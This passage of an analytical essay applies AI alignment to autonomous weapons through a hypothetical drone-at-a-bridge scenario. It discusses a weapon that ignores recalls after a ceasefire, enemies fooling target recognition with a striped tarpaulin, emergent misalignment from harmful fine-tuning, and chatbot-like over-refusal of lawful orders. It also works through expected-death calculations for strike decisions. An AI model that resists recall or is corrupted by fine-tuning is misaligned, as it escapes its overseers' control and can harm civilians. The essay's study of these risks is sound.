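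The goal therefore has to be conditional. Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*, describe the challenge as making sure that a weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects. This makes alignment depend much more on facts about the world. Striking a truck with four fighters in it and striking one with four civilians in it are the same action, with the same missile and the same flight path. A chatbot can often recognise a harmful request from the request itself, because instructions for making nerve gas look nothing like a recipe for soup. (Computer security is an exception, since the same code can test a network or break into it.)

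The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Harming virtuously?* summarises a 2024 panel in Toronto on what value alignment means where harm is an intended outcome. Leah West, who teaches international affairs and has served in the military, observed that the law of armed conflict does not require anyone to act with integrity or honesty. Branka Marijan, who researches military technology, warned that responsibility can spread across coders, engineers and users until nobody is responsible. The panellists also noted that international agreements use general language so that states with different priorities can accept them, which leaves engineers to make the judgment calls.

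The panel mainly recommended involving more disciplines and the public. That would help with choosing the conditions under which a weapon may kill, but it doesn't answer the question in the panel's title. The answer depends on whether killing in war is ever justified. If it is, a weapon that kills only when killing is justified is value-aligned, even though it does terrible harm. For a pacifist, who thinks killing in war is never justified, a value-aligned weapon would never fire.

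### Two aligned drones

If the other army sends its own drone to protect the truck, the two drones will attack each other because each does exactly what its commander wants. Better intent alignment would only make them fight more effectively. Civilian assistants can also have opposed principals, as when one bargains for the buyer of a house and another for the seller. But the buyer and seller both gain from a deal, and a court can enforce it.

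The drones can even leave both commanders worse off than necessary. Suppose each drone can either shoot immediately or first check whether the aircraft in front of it is carrying medicine. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each commander, using invented values, with Reed's first.

| | Enemy drone checks | Enemy drone shoots at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Reed's drone checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
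| **Reed's drone shoots at once** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Reed does better if his drone shoots at once, whatever the enemy drone does, and the same is true for his opponent. So both drones shoot and each commander gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both drones had checked. Improving either drone can't fix this. The armies would have to agree that both drones will check, and each would need a way to verify that the other complied. Speed makes the problem worse. Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist on the Toronto panel, warned that systems that decide faster than people could escalate a conflict rapidly.

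If both drones were instead aligned to correct values and had the same information, they would agree about which army, if either, had a right to the bridge, and at least one would stand down. But no army is likely to buy a drone that might conclude its own side was in the wrong.

### An enemy who studies the drone

Hamilton also warned the London conference how easy AI is to "trick and deceive", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Deception differs from ordinary error because an enemy can choose which errors the drone makes. Suppose the drone's software misses 1% of trucks in testing, always because of a particular striped tarpaulin. An enemy that captures a drone and discovers the pattern can put the same tarpaulin on every truck, raising the error rate to 100%.

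People constantly try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules too, but developers can study the attempts and correct the model, while an army may discover a trick only by losing the bridge. Even without deception, wars change from one to the next. In the Lieber Institute review, Zeskind argues that training data for the next war will therefore almost always be out of date. A war in the South China Sea, for example, would differ from the one in Ukraine.

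An enemy can also pretend to be the commander. A drone with perfect intent alignment is especially dangerous if it obeys the wrong person, so it has to check who is giving the orders. This check makes the drone harder to stop. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon with orders to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall after the fighting has died down, because the recall conflicts with its goal. In war, a weapon could have a better reason to ignore a recall, since an enemy might have forged it. Distrusting recalls makes a drone harder for an enemy to disarm, but the drone may then go on killing after a ceasefire. Cryptographic signatures help only as long as the enemy hasn't captured the keys.

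### Mistakes nobody can undo

Machines that learn by trial and error must fail many times. In his review, Zeskind describes a program that did well at many Atari games but scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do a long series of things right before earning any points. A program can lose that game thousands of times without hurting anybody, but Zeskind points out that when a weapon that attacks targets on the ground fails, it can kill civilians. Engineers can move most of the failures into simulation, but a drone will still make mistakes when it first encounters real roads.

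Zeskind recommends a precautionary principle for these weapons, under which a system in doubt should avoid irreversible or high-impact actions. Every strike is irreversible and high-impact, so a drone that followed the principle strictly would never fire at a truck it was only 90% sure was a target. But holding fire can also be irreversible if fighters in the truck then kill soldiers. The principle is most useful when waiting does little harm.

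*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers can't eliminate the risk of misalignment. Whoever chooses a robot's values can't represent everybody, the values may conflict or change, and engineers can't encode every exception. The paper compares this to designing a playground, where the designer can't stop children from falling but can make sure they don't fall far or land on concrete. It proposes three conditions for accepting the remaining risk.

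- The risk is limited, taking into account how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people are exposed, and how small risks add up.
- Somebody can justify it publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain redress.
- People can revise their assessment as circumstances change.

Van Lier and colleagues write about robots that keep learning in places such as homes and hospitals. They do not discuss weapons, but their conditions are a useful test for the drone at the bridge. An army can limit the harm by giving the drone one missile, a small area and a few hours, although a thousand such drones with the same fault could still make a thousand mistakes. They add that a low probability doesn't make an irreversible harm acceptable. A strict reading of this would rule out every weapon, including a rifle. A fairer version would compare the drone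 with whatever the army would use in its place.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. The bystanders bear the risk, Reed accepts it on their behalf, and few of them will get redress. Van Lier and colleagues stress that an organisation or even a majority can accept a technology whose risks are ethically unacceptable, so the army's approval is not enough to show that the risk is ethically acceptable. An army could meet the last condition by introducing the weapon in stages, as the paper recommends for robots, starting over open sea and moving to roads only after the weapon performs well there. But van Lier and colleagues also want people to be able to stop at any stage, and an army that is losing a war may skip stages instead.

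### Can enemies choose values fairly?

If a machine's values must be publicly justified, people who disagree about values need a way to choose them. Gabriel distinguishes six things that AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those shown in the person's behaviour), informed preferences, interests, or moral values. He prefers moral principles, which can combine obedience to a person with limits on what that person may order. His argument about how to choose these principles has four steps.

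1. People hold different moral beliefs, and many of these are reasonable.
2. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everybody else of it.
3. Building that theory into powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination.
4. So the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles among people who are free and equal.

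War is an attempt to impose one side's will on the other. A drone whose values came from a perfectly fair procedure would still be part of that attempt, so the procedure cannot remove domination from war. A fair procedure might still produce fair rules for how the two sides fight, and Gabriel suggests three procedures that could be tried.

The first approach looks for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Gabriel's example is human rights. The closest thing in war is the universally ratified Geneva Conventions, which work well for prisoners and hospitals. But Gabriel warns that people can agree on a word such as "fairness" and disagree about what it requires. The word "excessive" has the same problem when applied to civilian harm.

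The second procedure asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which they don't know their own beliefs or position in society. At the bridge, they would not know whether they would be a bystander, a fighter in the truck or one of Reed's soldiers. If they only wanted the best chance of survival, they would choose the option with the fewest expected deaths, counting everybody equally. Suppose the fighters would kill *k* of Reed's soldiers on average if they got through, and an immediate strike always stops them.

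| Option | Deaths in the truck and among bystanders | Deaths among Reed's soldiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, then strike | 0.6 × (4 + 0.2) = 2.52 | 0.4 × 0.9*k* = 0.36*k* | 2.52 + 0.36*k* |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0.9*k* | 0.9*k* |

The drone should hold fire if *k* is below about 4.7, wait if *k* is between about 4.7 and 9.7, and strike at once if *k* is higher. This answer is definite, unlike the law's, and is the same whether Reed or Marsh is in command. It also counts the deaths of enemy fighters as a loss, while both majors count stopping them as a gain. McMahan would object that soldiers who invade another country unjustly should not count equally with those who resist. Even someone who accepted the answer would have to explain why Reed should follow it once he knows which side he is on, especially if the enemy doesn't follow it.

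The third procedure is to add up people's views, for example by voting. Gabriel notes that some preferences are malicious and that a system shouldn't simply count them. In war, many people on both sides want the enemy to suffer. A joint vote would also favour the more populous country, and the smaller one would have no reason to accept the result.

So Gabriel's argument works better in peacetime than in war. Governments that negotiate before a war may not know who will attack whom, so they are partly behind a real veil of ignorance. Countries that expect to have the best drones can see through it, which may be one reason some resist a treaty. The argument also applies within a country, where voters, officers and companies disagree but still have to live together. Even there, Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used, so an elected government's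 choice of *c* can still be wrong.

He has since developed the view with Geoff Keeling. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, listed on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page, they call "helpful, honest and harmless" an incomplete guide for systems that work in many domains. According to the announcement of a talk by Gabriel, University of Oxford's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the principles should also be sensitive to context and open to public justification. Sensitivity to context would allow weapons to have their own principles, but a secret targeting doctrine would not be open to public justification.

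### What combat training might change

If weapons and assistants need different values, training a general model for combat could damage the values it already has. This worry comes from research on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. What the models learned therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

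Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields, and the misbehaviour spread to other subjects. Good advice in the same fields had no such effect. With a mixture of the two, the result depended on the share of bad advice. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour completely. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also points to several quick ways of repairing a model, but warns that the effect gives bad actors an easy way to corrupt one.

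A model's earlier good behaviour offers little protection against harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to make a model better behaved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The study then fine-tuned this model and three others separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned after each kind of fine-tuning.

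Emergent misalignment is probably less mysterious than its name suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that models misbehaved more on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training examples. The average rank correlation between misbehaviour and distance from the training examples was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less misbehaviour. The exact rates of misbehaviour are less reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that they depend on the model, training data and scoring method, and that researchers can mistake a general loss of ability for misalignment.

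None of these studies trained a model for combat, and no public experiment on military training has turned up. There are reasons to expect either result. Examples of lawful strikes are correct answers to violent questions, so they resemble the good advice more than the bad. Betley's security class also suggests that a legitimate purpose can keep the effect from spreading. But real military records include mistaken strikes and probably some criminal ones, and a trainer may not know which those are. A general model has also learned from its earlier training that killing people is wrong, and combat training might either teach it a narrow exception or weaken the rule.

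Researchers could help settle this by training one copy of a model on lawful strikes, another on unlawful strikes and a third on military logistics, then asking all three about medicine, policing and honesty. If the first copy gave worse answers than the third, the training on lawful strikes would itself have done some damage.

### One model or two

Until somebody runs such an experiment, an army has to decide under uncertainty whether to use one general model for everything or a separate one for combat. A general model understands more of the world and has many users, who find its faults sooner. Large general models also did better on the law than small ones in the WARBENCH tests. But a general model may be as cautious in combat as a chatbot and refuse lawful orders, and training it to be less cautious could change how it treats everybody else.

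A separate model keeps those changes away from civilians. Its makers could also give it a much narrower job, which would make it easier to test. However, it would have fewer users, and secrecy would keep most outside researchers from examining it. The separation would also be incomplete, because developers will probably start from a copy of a general model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and the copy inherits the original's faults along with its knowledge.

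For a weapon that fires without human approval, a separate model with a narrow job seems the better choice, and its developers should never merge it into a model for the public. A general model makes more sense for planning, where an officer can question its advice. Li and colleagues' results suggest checking for damage from combat training first in tasks close to combat. If the army at the bridge also wanted the drone's model to help medics decide which wounded to treat first, it could run the triage scenarios by Hu and colleagues before and after the combat training, and withhold the model from the medics if its answers got worse.
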